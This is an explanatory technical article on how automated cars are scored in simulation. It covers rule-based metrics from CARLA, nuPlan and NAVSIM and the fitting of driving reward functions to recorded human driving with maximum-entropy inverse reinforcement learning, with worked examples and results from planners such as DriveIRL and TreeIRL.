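# Scoring automated cars in simulation with a reward function learned from human driving

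## Judging an automated car in simulation

A reward function assigns a number to a piece of driving, with higher numbers for better driving. Engineers can write one by hand, or they can fit one to recordings of human driving so that the choices people made score highly. To judge an automated car with a fitted reward function, a tester runs the car through a traffic situation in a simulator, scores what it did, and compares that score with the score of the best thing it could have done.

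Simulators make it easy to watch automated cars drive, including in situations too dangerous to stage on a road, but somebody still has to decide how well each car drove. The method addresses this problem.

### Planners, scenarios and loops

A tester scores the car under test, meaning the automated vehicle or its driving software. Much of the interest is in the planner, the part of the software that picks a path and speed for the next few seconds. It does this after other parts have worked out where the road runs and where other road users are. The planner outputs a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and brake.

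A scenario is a traffic situation defined by a stretch of road, the other road users and a starting state. Some scenarios come from recordings. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, which draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and sorts it into 73 scenario types. Developers build other scenarios from scratch, often in CARLA, an open-source simulator with configurable streets, weather, traffic and sensors (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*).

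Testers can run a planner through a scenario in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded moment, and the tester compares it with what the human driver did next. The car never follows the proposed trajectory. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planner's chosen path, the scene develops, and the planner has to plan again from where that path has taken the car.

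Open-loop testing needs few resources but can be badly misleading. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned position and the recorded one. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a merge, where joining a lane now or a little later can be equally good, yet displacement error penalises whichever option the recorded driver didn't take. The measure also gives unduly good scores to planners that merely extrapolate. AD-MLP is a small neural network that plans from the car's own motion, with no input about the road or other traffic. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), it reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes, a widely used dataset in which about three quarters of the situations are plain straight driving. But it performs poorly in closed loop. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*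 (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists it with a success rate of zero and a driving score of 18 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 CARLA routes, compared with a driving score of 81 for the paper's own planner.

Closed-loop testing also has a weak point in how it simulates other road users. The simplest option is to replay them from the recording, but a replayed car does not react to the car under test. nuPlan therefore also offers reactive traffic, in which the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged them too hard to model.

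NAVSIM, a benchmark built on nuPlan's recordings, falls between the two kinds of test. The planner makes one plan from real sensor data, and a simulated controller follows it for four seconds among replayed traffic. In a comparison of 151 planners on 396 scenarios, the NAVSIM score tracked nuPlan's closed-loop score better than displacement-based scoring did. The developers acknowledge that a planner can do well on NAVSIM and badly in closed loop, because following a fixed plan for four seconds doesn't let errors build up or anyone react.

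### Why "no crash" is too coarse

Suppose the car under test is joining a motorway at 20 metres per second, and a car in the nearest lane is coming up from behind at 30. In one run, the car under test lets the faster car pass and joins after it, so the other driver doesn't have to react. In another run, it pulls in 25 metres ahead of the faster car. The driver behind takes a second to react, by which time the gap is 15 metres, then brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared, and ends up 5 metres from the bumper in front. Neither run contains a collision, but most people would say that only the first was good driving.

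A collision count scores both runs the same. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of driving rewards that consist only of a crash penalty: near-misses score the same as safe driving, and a slow-speed bump receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Crashes are also rare enough among competent planners that counting them would distinguish few planners from one another.

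### Scores built from rules

The common remedy is a rule-based score, which combines several hand-written checks into one number. CARLA's public leaderboard uses a simple one. For each route,

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completed and P is an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the penalty as

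P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ nⱼ)

with nⱼ the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ a coefficient for its severity. Hitting a pedestrian has a coefficient of 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.7, hitting a fixed object 0.6, running a red light 0.4 and running a stop sign 0.25. A car that finishes its route after one collision with a vehicle and one red light scores 100 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.4), or about 48.

This formula replaced one that could reward a planner for stopping early. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set out the previous version, in which each infraction multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Under that rule, a poor planner that hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route scores 6 after one tenth, 7.2 after two, 6.5 after three and 0.6 at the finish, so it scores highest if it stops a fifth of the way along. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025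 because teams were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. Under the new rule, the same planner's score rises all the way to the finish, where it reaches 12.5.

nuPlan and NAVSIM share a different structure. A few hard checks multiply the total, so that failing one can bring the whole score to zero, and the remaining terms go into a weighted average. For NAVSIM the result is the PDM Score, after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner:

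PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car under test causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is progress along the route. TTC and C are pass-or-fail checks. TTC checks time to collision, the time until the car would hit something if both kept their present speed and heading. C checks acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) against comfort limits. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives the pass mark for time to collision in nuPlan's version as 0.95 seconds. NAVSIM's second version adds further terms, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) lists in full. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) notes that this version also gives full marks on any check that the recorded human failed.

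| Score | Checks that multiply the total | Terms in the weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, closed loop | at-fault collision, drivable area, minimum progress, driving direction | time to collision 5, progress 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | at-fault collision, drivable area | time to collision 5, progress 5, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | at-fault collision, drivable area, driving direction, traffic lights | time to collision 5, progress 5, lane keeping 2, comfort 2, extended comfort 2 |

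These scores are a large advance on counting crashes, but they can still rank an inconsiderate motorway merge above a considerate one. In the run where the car pulls in front, time to collision never drops below about 1.4 seconds, comfortably above nuPlan's pass mark. If everything else is in order, that run scores 1.00. The car that waits covers less ground, and if it manages 90% of the recorded driver's progress, it scores (4.5 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 0.97. CARLA's list of infractions does not include making another driver brake. With replayed traffic, the car behind does not brake and drives into the back of the car under test, but the collision is not penalised because rear-end impacts do not count as the tested car's fault. NAVSIM's developers acknowledge that their score therefore gives little weight to anything behind the vehicle. Caesar and colleagues proposed in 2021 to score the gap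 to the following car in a lane change, but the nuPlan score of 2024 has no separate term for it.

### Who chose the weights

Adding a missing term is easy, but someone also has to decide how much each term should count relative to the others, which is harder. In the PDM Score, failing the comfort check lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress, and failing the time-to-collision check lowers it as much as making no progress at all.

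In 2021 Caesar and colleagues had not settled how to combine the measures. They listed a weighted sum, a weighted sum of violations above some threshold, and a strict hierarchy as candidates, and invited other researchers to help choose. Karnchanachari and colleagues later published the weights in the table, explaining that the weights reflect each measure's importance. NAVSIM took its weights of 5, 5 and 2 from the 2023 nuPlan competition and from PDM-Closed, a planner that uses them to choose its own path. NAVSIM also measures a car's progress relative to that planner's. Researchers have mostly kept these weights since, and *ReactDrive* (2026) still reports results with the defaults.

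NAVSIM's developers defend their choice of weights as reasonable and robust because the top three entries in their 2024 competition kept their ranks when every term had equal weight. This is weak support, since it tests one alternative on three entries that presumably did well on every term, and weights matter least for such planners. They matter more when planners have close totals but different scores on the individual terms. The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on NAVSIM and lose nearly all the missing points on progress, which is measured against PDM-Closed rather than other people. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 for a planner called DrivoR, which is close enough to the human score that a modest change of weights could reverse their order.

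One response is to stop relying on a single total score. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a count of the scenarios in which a planner scores above 0.5 on every core measure, so a high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on another. This helps with diagnosis, but the 0.5 threshold is also chosen by hand. Knox and colleagues, whose work Abouelazm and colleagues review, found that hand-written driving rewards often contain plain mistakes as well as debatable choices.

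### Inferring the weights from human driving

People already make these trade-offs whenever they drive. A driver who waits for a bigger gap gives up some progress to spare someone else from braking, and from enough of these choices we can learn something about how drivers weigh one against the other. Rule-based scores already use human driving in a small way, since Karnchanachari and colleagues set nuPlan's pass marks partly by reference to natural human driving, but it could also be used to set the weights.

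A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as the gap to the car ahead, the peak jerk, or the deceleration that a merge forces on the following driver. In its simplest form the reward function is a weighted sum of features:

reward = w₁ f₁ + w₂ f₂ + … + wₖ fₖ

A demonstration is a stretch of human driving, recorded on the road or in a driving simulator. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the observed driving would be a good choice. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a program is given a reward and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. If drivers in the recordings regularly pass up gaps that would make someone brake, the fitted weight on forced braking comes out negative. A merge that makes nobody brake can then score higher than one that does, without anyone having set the weight by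 hand. Engineers still have to use their judgement to choose the features.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem of learning a reward function from behaviour its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also identified its central difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a useless one that gives zero to everything. Pieter Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to driving in 2004, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features and looked for a way of driving whose features matched the demonstrator's on average. On a simulated highway, their program learned several driving styles from short demonstrations. They aimed to make a machine drive, not to score its driving.

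The later literature shows the same difference in purpose, and a learned driving reward can be used in three ways. An engineer can build it into a planner, which generates candidate trajectories and drives the one with the highest reward. A simulation developer can give it to the other vehicles so that they behave more like human drivers. A tester can use it to judge a car whose own software may be built on entirely different principles. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, survey models of individual drivers and give them two main purposes in simulation, developing the automated car's driving and populating the traffic around it. What follows is mainly about judging a car under test, which has the least published work of the three uses.

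Much of the evidence about learned driving rewards comes from planning and traffic modelling, and only part of it applies to testing. A planner needs its reward function to rank a good trajectory first among the candidates it considers, and the order of the bad ones matters little. Simulated traffic needs to reproduce the full range of human behaviour, including lapses. A tester needs sensible scores for whatever the car under test does, even if no driver in the recordings did it.

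## Fitting a reward function to recorded human driving

To fit a reward function, researchers collect recordings of human driving, choose which features to measure, and generate other trajectories the driver could have taken from the same starting state. They then adjust the feature weights until the human choices have a high probability, and check that the weights have stopped changing. The studies below did this to plan driving or to model traffic. A tester scoring a car would follow the same steps, and each choice would affect the scores.

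### Recording people as they drive

The most widely used recordings come from cameras on tall buildings. In 2005 the US Department of Transportation's Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM) filmed two Californian motorways, I-80 and US-101, and software tracked every vehicle over a stretch of 500 to 640 metres. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) reports that the dataset became the de facto standard in traffic flow research. The cameras recorded each car and everything around it, and drivers had little reason to notice them. However, the cameras recorded nothing about the drivers themselves, such as where they were heading or whether they had seen the car beside them.

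The tracking is also poor. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, found that about a tenth of the accelerations in the main files exceeded 3 metres per second squared in magnitude, and that speeds clustered at certain values. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) puts the share of such accelerations at over 11% for the US-101 recording from 7:50 to 8:05 in the morning. It also shows one driver apparently switching between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Res-UNet+* (2022) reports faults at almost every shockwave, the wave of braking that runs backwards through dense traffic. These faults matter because drivers in a shockwave are making exactly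 the trade-off between speed and closeness that a reward function is meant to capture. Coifman and a co-author re-extracted the vehicles by hand from the US government's video and found 23% more of them.

Small position errors do a lot of damage because speed and acceleration come from differences between successive positions. If the errors in successive frames are independent, with standard deviation σ, and the frames are Δt apart, then Thiemann and colleagues' formulas give

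error in speed = σ / (√2 Δt)

error in acceleration = √6 σ / Δt²

At NGSIM's ten frames per second, a 1 centimetre error in position produces an error of 0.07 metres per second in speed and 2.4 metres per second squared in acceleration. Calculating jerk takes one more difference, and by the same arithmetic its error is about 45 metres per second cubed, far more than the jerk any driver produces in ordinary traffic.

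Researchers therefore smooth the tracks, which removes real behaviour along with the noise. Thiemann and colleagues smooth acceleration with weights that decay exponentially over 4 seconds. If a driver braked for one second at 5 metres per second squared, as hard as the driver who was cut off in the motorway merge, this filter would reduce the peak deceleration to about 0.6 metres per second squared. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted rewards to the same 7:50 to 8:05 recording and used a gentler filter with 2-second windows.

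Drones give cleaner tracks. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed German motorways from a drone and extracted the tracks of 110,000 vehicles from 16.5 hours of video, with a position error of about one pixel, or 10 centimetres. They argue that drivers hardly notice a drone hovering high beside the road and so drive as they normally would. But they filmed only by day in sunny, windless weather, and each vehicle stays in view for a median of 13.6 seconds.

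A car with its own sensors can record one driver for a whole trip and in almost any weather, but it measures distant road users less accurately and can miss those hidden behind others. Krajewski and colleagues add that volunteers in such studies know they are being recorded and may not represent drivers in general, and that visible sensors may change how other people drive around the car.

Fleet logs may also include driving by software. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) fits a reward to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds 104,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. It uses only the track labelled as the self-driving car, because those tracks contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. This selection makes the demonstrations cleaner but unrepresentative of ordinary driving. If software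 controlled the car for part of the log, the fitted reward weights also partly describe the software's driving rather than a person's.

A driving simulator has no tracking error because its program already has every car's exact position. It also lets many people drive the identical scene, which never happens on a road, and lets researchers stage near-collisions. But participants know they can't get hurt. If they accept smaller gaps than they would on a road, the fitted reward function will put too little weight on closeness, and the bias will probably be worst in dangerous scenes, which are a main reason for using a simulator. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* compared 30 experienced drivers in two simulators and in an on-road test with an expert assessor. Harder scenarios had the expected effects in the simulators, but how people drove there had little relation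 to how they drove on the road. The road test may partly explain this, since a driver's errors of one kind on the road were also only weakly related to their errors of other kinds.

### Choosing features

The usual features cover progress, comfort, and distance from other vehicles. Huang, Wu and Lv measure speed, acceleration, jerk, and closeness to the cars in front and behind. They define closeness as exp(−h), where h is the time headway, the number of seconds the following car needs to reach the leading car's present position. Closeness is 0.37 at a headway of 1 second and 0.05 at 3 seconds. They also add up the braking that the car forces on drivers behind it, a term that CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM lack.

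How a feature is defined can matter as much as its weight. Huang, Wu and Lv use speed itself, so if its weight is positive, driving faster raises the reward, other things being equal. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, use the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, so driving above the limit is penalised as much as driving equally far below it. If a tester scored a speeding car with both rewards, the speeding could raise one score and lower the other. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Behavior Modeling Based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that a better set of features cut planning error on unseen motorway driving by 14.4%, while a better model of the surrounding traffic cut it by 4.3%.

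Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset so that it runs from 0 to 1, and Huang, Wu and Lv do the same. This puts features with different units on a common scale, but the scale depends on the most extreme trajectory in the data, so a weight of 2 on closeness in one dataset does not mean the same as a weight of 2 in another.

### Generating what the driver could have done

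A driver's choice is informative only when compared with the alternatives. Huang, Wu and Lv generate about 30 alternative trajectories for each 5-second demonstration. Each starts with the car's actual position, speed and acceleration, and ends at a speed within 5 metres per second of the initial one, in the same lane or the lane to its left or right. A polynomial curve smoothly connects the start and end. A simulator then plays out each trajectory. The surrounding cars follow their recorded paths until the simulated car gets in their way, and then the Intelligent Driver Model takes over and makes them brake.

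Other teams search more widely. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) uses Volkswagen's planner, which produces about 4,000 candidates each time it plans. Its recordings were of static environments, and it left out other road users. Wu and colleagues look for collision-free paths, smooth them so that a car could follow them, and vary the speed along each one. They generate separate speed profiles for yielding and going first when two cars are heading for the same point.

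The human's exact trajectory is almost never among the candidates, so the fitting method needs a substitute. Rosbach and colleagues use the planner trajectories closest to the human's path. Huang, Liu and colleagues use the candidate whose end point is nearest to the human's.

Huang, Wu and Lv instead replace the human track with a polynomial that has the same start and end. Recorded tracks are jittery and their candidates are smooth, so the human track had more jerk than the candidates. A fitted reward function could explain this only by rewarding jerk, as if drivers wanted it. Replacing the track avoids this problem, but the comfort weights then describe idealised curves rather than the exact paths people drove.

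### The maximum-entropy model

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the usual way of fitting the weights in 2008, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f(ξ) be the list of features of a trajectory ξ, and let f̄ be their average over the human demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce that average. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible, and so assumes as little as possible beyond the averages. Formally, it maximises

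−Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ)

subject to Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) = f̄ and Σ P(ξ) = 1. To solve this, attach a multiplier to each feature constraint, collect these multipliers in a list w, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero. This gives log P(ξ) = −w·f(ξ) + constant, or

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z, with R(ξ) = −w·f(ξ)

Here w·f is the weighted sum of the features, with the multipliers as weights. The minus sign is a convention for features that drivers want to keep small, so a positive weight means drivers avoid the feature. Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories available from that starting state, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

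In this model, people usually choose good trajectories but not always the best one. If one trajectory has a reward 1 higher than another, drivers are about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The ratios between the weights describe how drivers trade one feature off against another, and the overall size of the weights describes how consistently drivers make those tradeoffs. A driver with very large weights would pick the best trajectory nearly every time.

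Fitting means choosing w to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. For a single demonstration ξ_D, the log-likelihood is

L(w) = log P(ξ_D) = −w·f(ξ_D) − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to w is −Σ P(ξ) f(ξ), which is minus the average of the features under the model. So the gradient of L is

Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) − f(ξ_D)

or expected features minus demonstrated features. If the model expects more closeness than the human accepted, the gradient for closeness is positive and its weight goes up. With many demonstrations, the gradients add, each computed with its own starting state and its own Z. The log-likelihood has no lesser peaks on which the climb could get stuck, because its matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the features.

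The difficulty is computing Z. A 5-second trajectory at ten steps per second involves 50 choices of acceleration and 50 of steering. With only ten options for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ trajectories to add up. Researchers therefore sum over the generated candidates instead:

Z ≈ exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) + … + exp(R(τ_K))

where τ₁ to τ_K are the K candidates that share the demonstration's starting state.

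### A worked example

Suppose a driver is following another car, and each possible trajectory is described by two features scaled from 0 to 1: speed deficit (how far the car falls short of its desired speed) and closeness to the car ahead. Of three candidate trajectories, B keeps the car at its desired speed and ends up right behind the other car, C stays well back, and A, the one the human drove, is in between.

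| Trajectory | Speed deficit | Closeness | Probability at zero weights | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (driven) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

With both weights at zero, every reward is zero and each trajectory has probability 1/3. The expected features are therefore the averages across the three trajectories, (0.267, 0.4). Subtracting A's features gives a gradient of (0.067, 0.1). Both numbers are positive because the human had a smaller speed shortfall than the average candidate and stayed further from the car ahead.

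A step of size 10 along the gradient gives w = (0.67, 1.0). The rewards are now −0.43 for A, −0.80 for B and −0.50 for C. Their exponentials are 0.648, 0.449 and 0.607, which add up to Z = 1.704, so P(A) is 0.648 / 1.704, or about 0.38. The next step uses the new gradient, (0.090, 0.061).

### Why the weights need more than one demonstration

With only this demonstration, the fitting never converges. A has a higher reward than B when the closeness weight is more than 0.4 times the speed weight, and a higher reward than C when it is less than twice the speed weight. Any positive weights between those limits make A the best choice, and scaling both up by the same factor always makes A more probable. P(A) is 0.65 at (6.7, 10) and 0.999 at (67, 100), but it never reaches 1.

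From the demonstration, we can estimate to within a factor of five how this driver trades speed for distance, but we can't tell how consistently they do so because we have seen them choose only once.

Pooling demonstrations helps keep the weights finite because people are not consistent. Suppose that in ten drives from the same starting state, people chose A six times, B twice and C twice. The best fit now reproduces those proportions exactly, with weights of about (4.8, 4.1), and larger weights would make the B and C drives too improbable. Each road recording contains a different scene, but the weights still stay finite if no single set of weights can explain every choice perfectly.

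Some features are hard to fit however much data there is. Real drivers hardly ever crash, and if some candidates crash but no demonstration does, the gradient for collisions is positive at every step and the weight grows without limit. Huang, Wu and Lv fix that weight by hand at a large penalty of 10, and found this more accurate than learning it. Tracking errors can cause the opposite problem. Krajewski and colleagues note that the raw NGSIM tracks contain collisions that never happened. A reward function fitted to those collisions would penalise crashes too lightly.

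The general remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights. Huang, Wu and Lv subtract λ times the sum of the squared weights, and chose λ = 0.01 after also trying 0.1 and 0.001. In the three-candidate example with the single demonstration of A, the weights stop growing at about (3.1, 2.9) with λ = 0.01, where P(A) is 0.51. With λ = 0.001, they stop at about (10, 9), where P(A) is 0.84. Both fits use the same demonstration, so the penalty almost entirely determines the size of these weights. Wu and colleagues penalise the absolute values of the weights instead, which tends to push the less useful ones to zero.

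### How the sampler changes the weights

The candidates also affect the fitted weights, because they determine Z. Suppose the sampler in the same example produces C twice. At zero weights, the model now gives C a total probability of one half, and the gradient changes from (0.067, 0.1) to (0.15, 0.025). The first step now raises the speed weight six times as much as the closeness weight, whereas before it raised the closeness weight more. With the ten pooled drives, the fitted weights change from (4.8, 4.1) to (7.0, 5.0). A sampler that generates many slow candidates therefore makes drivers seem to value speed more than they do, because the fit must give those candidates a low probability to match how rarely drivers chose them.

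Wu and colleagues address this by dividing the space of feature values into bins and resampling the candidates so that each bin holds about the same number. On recordings from US roundabouts, this raised the log-likelihood of unseen human trajectories from −259 to −239 for cars driving alone, and from −557 to −516 for cars merging in front of or behind another. The average distance between predicted and actual paths fell for the cars driving alone but rose slightly for the merging ones. Even spacing is a reasonable default, but it also depends on the features, because adding one creates new bins and changes which candidates count.

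Some methods estimate Z without a spread of candidates. One uses only the best trajectory under the current weights, and another fits a bell-shaped curve around the demonstration. Wu and colleagues' sampling method did better than both, with a log-likelihood of −239 for cars driving alone, compared with −399 for the single best trajectory and −662 for the bell curve. But this comparison gives sampling an advantage, because they calculated all three likelihoods over candidates from their own sampler. The computing times are easier to trust. Sampling took 6 minutes, compared with 30 hours for the single best trajectory and 1 hour for the bell curve.

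The behaviour of other traffic also affects Z. When Huang, Wu and Lv made the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths without reacting, the fit was slightly better on the demonstrations used for fitting but worse on new ones. They attribute this to many candidates colliding with cars that would have braked in reality. Those candidates become improbable, so Z is too small and the human's choice gets too high a probability.

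The paths that the sampler leaves out may matter most to a tester, because a car under test may take them. Wu and colleagues generate only collision-free paths, so their fit gives no information about how bad a collision is. Huang, Wu and Lv acknowledge that their candidates may not cover every possible manoeuvre. Each candidate is a single smooth curve to one final lane, so none represents a driver who starts to change lanes and then backs out.

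### Checking that the fit has settled

The gradient is zero at the best weights, so the expected and demonstrated features match, apart from a small mismatch due to the penalty. Wu and colleagues stop when the difference between the two falls below a threshold. Huang, Wu and Lv run 200 rounds and watch the likelihood level off. Rosbach and colleagues track the gap in expected reward between all the planner's trajectories and those closest to the human's. This gap fell by 67% on curved roads and 63% on straight ones.

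These checks show that the fit has converged for the given features and candidates. They can't show that a feature is missing or that the sampler is biased, since the fit in the example converges just as well when C appears twice. Rosbach and colleagues' candidates also depend on the starting reward, because their planner discards low-reward options as it searches. When they started from an expert's hand-tuned weights, the stand-ins for the human drive were 7% closer to it than when they started from random weights. A tester would learn more by refitting with a different sampler and seeing whether the ranking of the cars changes.

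### One reward for each driver or one for all

Pooling assumes that the drivers want roughly the same thing. Wu and colleagues state this assumption and describe their reward as an average over the drivers in the dataset. When drivers differ, pooling can produce badly wrong weights. Suppose that in the three-candidate example half the drivers chose B, half chose C and nobody chose A. Positive weights can explain each group separately, since (10, 1) makes B the best choice and (1, 10) makes C the best. But fitting a single reward to everyone starts with a gradient of (−0.033, −0.05), and both weights turn negative, which would mean that people like both driving slowly and tailgating.

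The alternative is to fit a separate reward to each driver. Huang, Wu and Lv did this for 100 drivers on US-101 and predicted each car's position after 5 seconds with an average error of 2.07 metres, compared with 2.68 metres for a shared reward. Some of that advantage probably comes from the design of the test. They cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of recording into 50 stretches of 5 seconds, which have to overlap, and randomly chose 35 for fitting and 15 for testing. Most test stretches therefore contain driving that was also used to fit that driver's reward. They fitted the shared reward to only 20 vehicles, so it used no data from at least 80 of the 100 drivers.

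Fitting one reward function to each group of similar drivers is a compromise between fitting one to everyone and fitting one to each driver. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this to create varied traffic for simulations. They grouped vehicles from a German drone dataset by the share of time they spent in risky situations, which gave 7,776 normal drivers, 2,297 cautious ones and 7 aggressive ones. The aggressive group's weights are the largest in magnitude on all ten features. They interpret the differences between the groups as driving style, but we'd also expect very large weights from a fit to seven vehicles, because a single set of weights can explain their choices almost perfectly.

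A reward shared across drivers gives each car one score, while a separate reward for each driver gives it several, and the tester must decide whose driving the car should match. There may be too little data per driver to fit separate rewards. Huang, Wu and Lv had only about a minute of driving from each person, and the typical vehicle in highD is in view for less than a quarter of that. Anyone who wants a separate reward for each driver will probably need fleet logs or a simulator.

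## Neural-network reward models

A weighted sum of features trades one feature against another at the same rate everywhere. If drivers on a motorway give up 2 metres per second of speed for a certain reduction in closeness to the next car, the fitted reward applies the same trade-off outside a school, unless an engineer adds a feature for schools. A neural network removes this restriction. It computes a single reward by passing the features through layers of adjustable parameters, so the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

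The maximum-entropy model stays the same. For one demonstration ξ_D, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇R(ξ_D) − Σ P(ξ) ∇R(ξ)

where ∇R lists how much the reward changes with each parameter of the network. With R = −w·f, this becomes expected features minus demonstrated features, as before. However, the log-likelihood can now have many peaks, so two training runs on the same recordings can produce different rewards. There is also no short list of weights that tells a tester how the network trades speed for distance.

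### Networks that score candidate trajectories

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from the self-driving car company Motional that uses such a network to choose the car's trajectory. The planner generates 50 to 150 candidates along the car's lane, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A hand-written safety filter checks what would happen if the car followed each candidate for one second and then braked, while the other vehicles braked hard. It discards any candidate that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. The network scores the remaining candidates, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

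The scorer uses six groups of features: time to collision, the gap and relative speed to the car ahead, peak jerk, peak sideways acceleration, speed-limit compliance, and how smoothly the plan continues the last second of driving. A small network processes each group, and another layer adjusts each result based on the others. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted results. In simulation, this design had a collision rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for a version that kept the groups separate and 0.9% for a plain network that took in all the features at once.

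The training data cover about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas. Phan-Minh and colleagues use the nearest candidate path in place of the human's recorded path, after removing candidates that might be unsafe. When they left those candidates in, the collision rate rose to 3.6%. When they used the recorded path itself, the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55, probably because recorded paths contain the jitter that Huang, Wu and Lv removed with polynomials. The scorer therefore learns from a cleaned-up version of human driving that includes some hand-written judgement about safety.

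They also multiply each demonstration's contribution to the training loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model gives to the human's choice. A demonstration with P = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one with P = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81, so training concentrates on choices the model predicts poorly. This made the planner slightly safer. But the difference between two rewards no longer gives the odds of people choosing one trajectory over the other, which matters to a tester who wants to interpret the size of a score as well as the ranking.

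In 3,000 closed-loop scenarios with replayed traffic, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.1% with the safety filter and 0.3% without it, compared with 0.5% for the Intelligent Driver Model. On the Las Vegas Strip, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles autonomously with the filter, and the safety driver took over only where the test required it. Without the filter, it drove 8.8 of 11 miles autonomously, and the safety driver also took over twice because of undesired behaviour.

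Most of DriveIRL's candidates are unsuitable in any given scene because the generator produces them the same way in every scene. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of possible actions and concentrates on the branches that have scored well so far. The search proposes 100 trajectories, and a scorer trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving picks the most human-like. A hand-written reward with hand-set weights on collisions, speed, acceleration and jerk guides the search, so the learned scorer chooses only among trajectories that this reward has already favoured.

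Tomov and colleagues compared four planners in simulation and on public roads in Las Vegas.

| Planner | Average distance from the human's path, 7,051 scenarios | At-fault collisions per scenario, 134 difficult cut-ins | Road miles driven | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 3.82 m | 0.31 | 116 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | 3.53 m | 0.34 | 64 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 3.56 m | 0.16 | 88 | 6.8 |
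| TreeIRL | 3.75 m | 0.19 | 268 | 17.9 |

The best evidence for the learned scorer is the comparison between TreeIRL and tree search alone, since both use the same search. Adding the scorer cut collisions in the cut-ins by about 40% and more than doubled the distance between takeovers. On the road, TreeIRL was about 12 times better than DriveIRL when all safety takeovers are counted. Tomov and colleagues describe the improvement in safety as close to two orders of magnitude, which is true of takeovers for failing to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement, and when the team re-ran them in simulation, many did not end in a collision.

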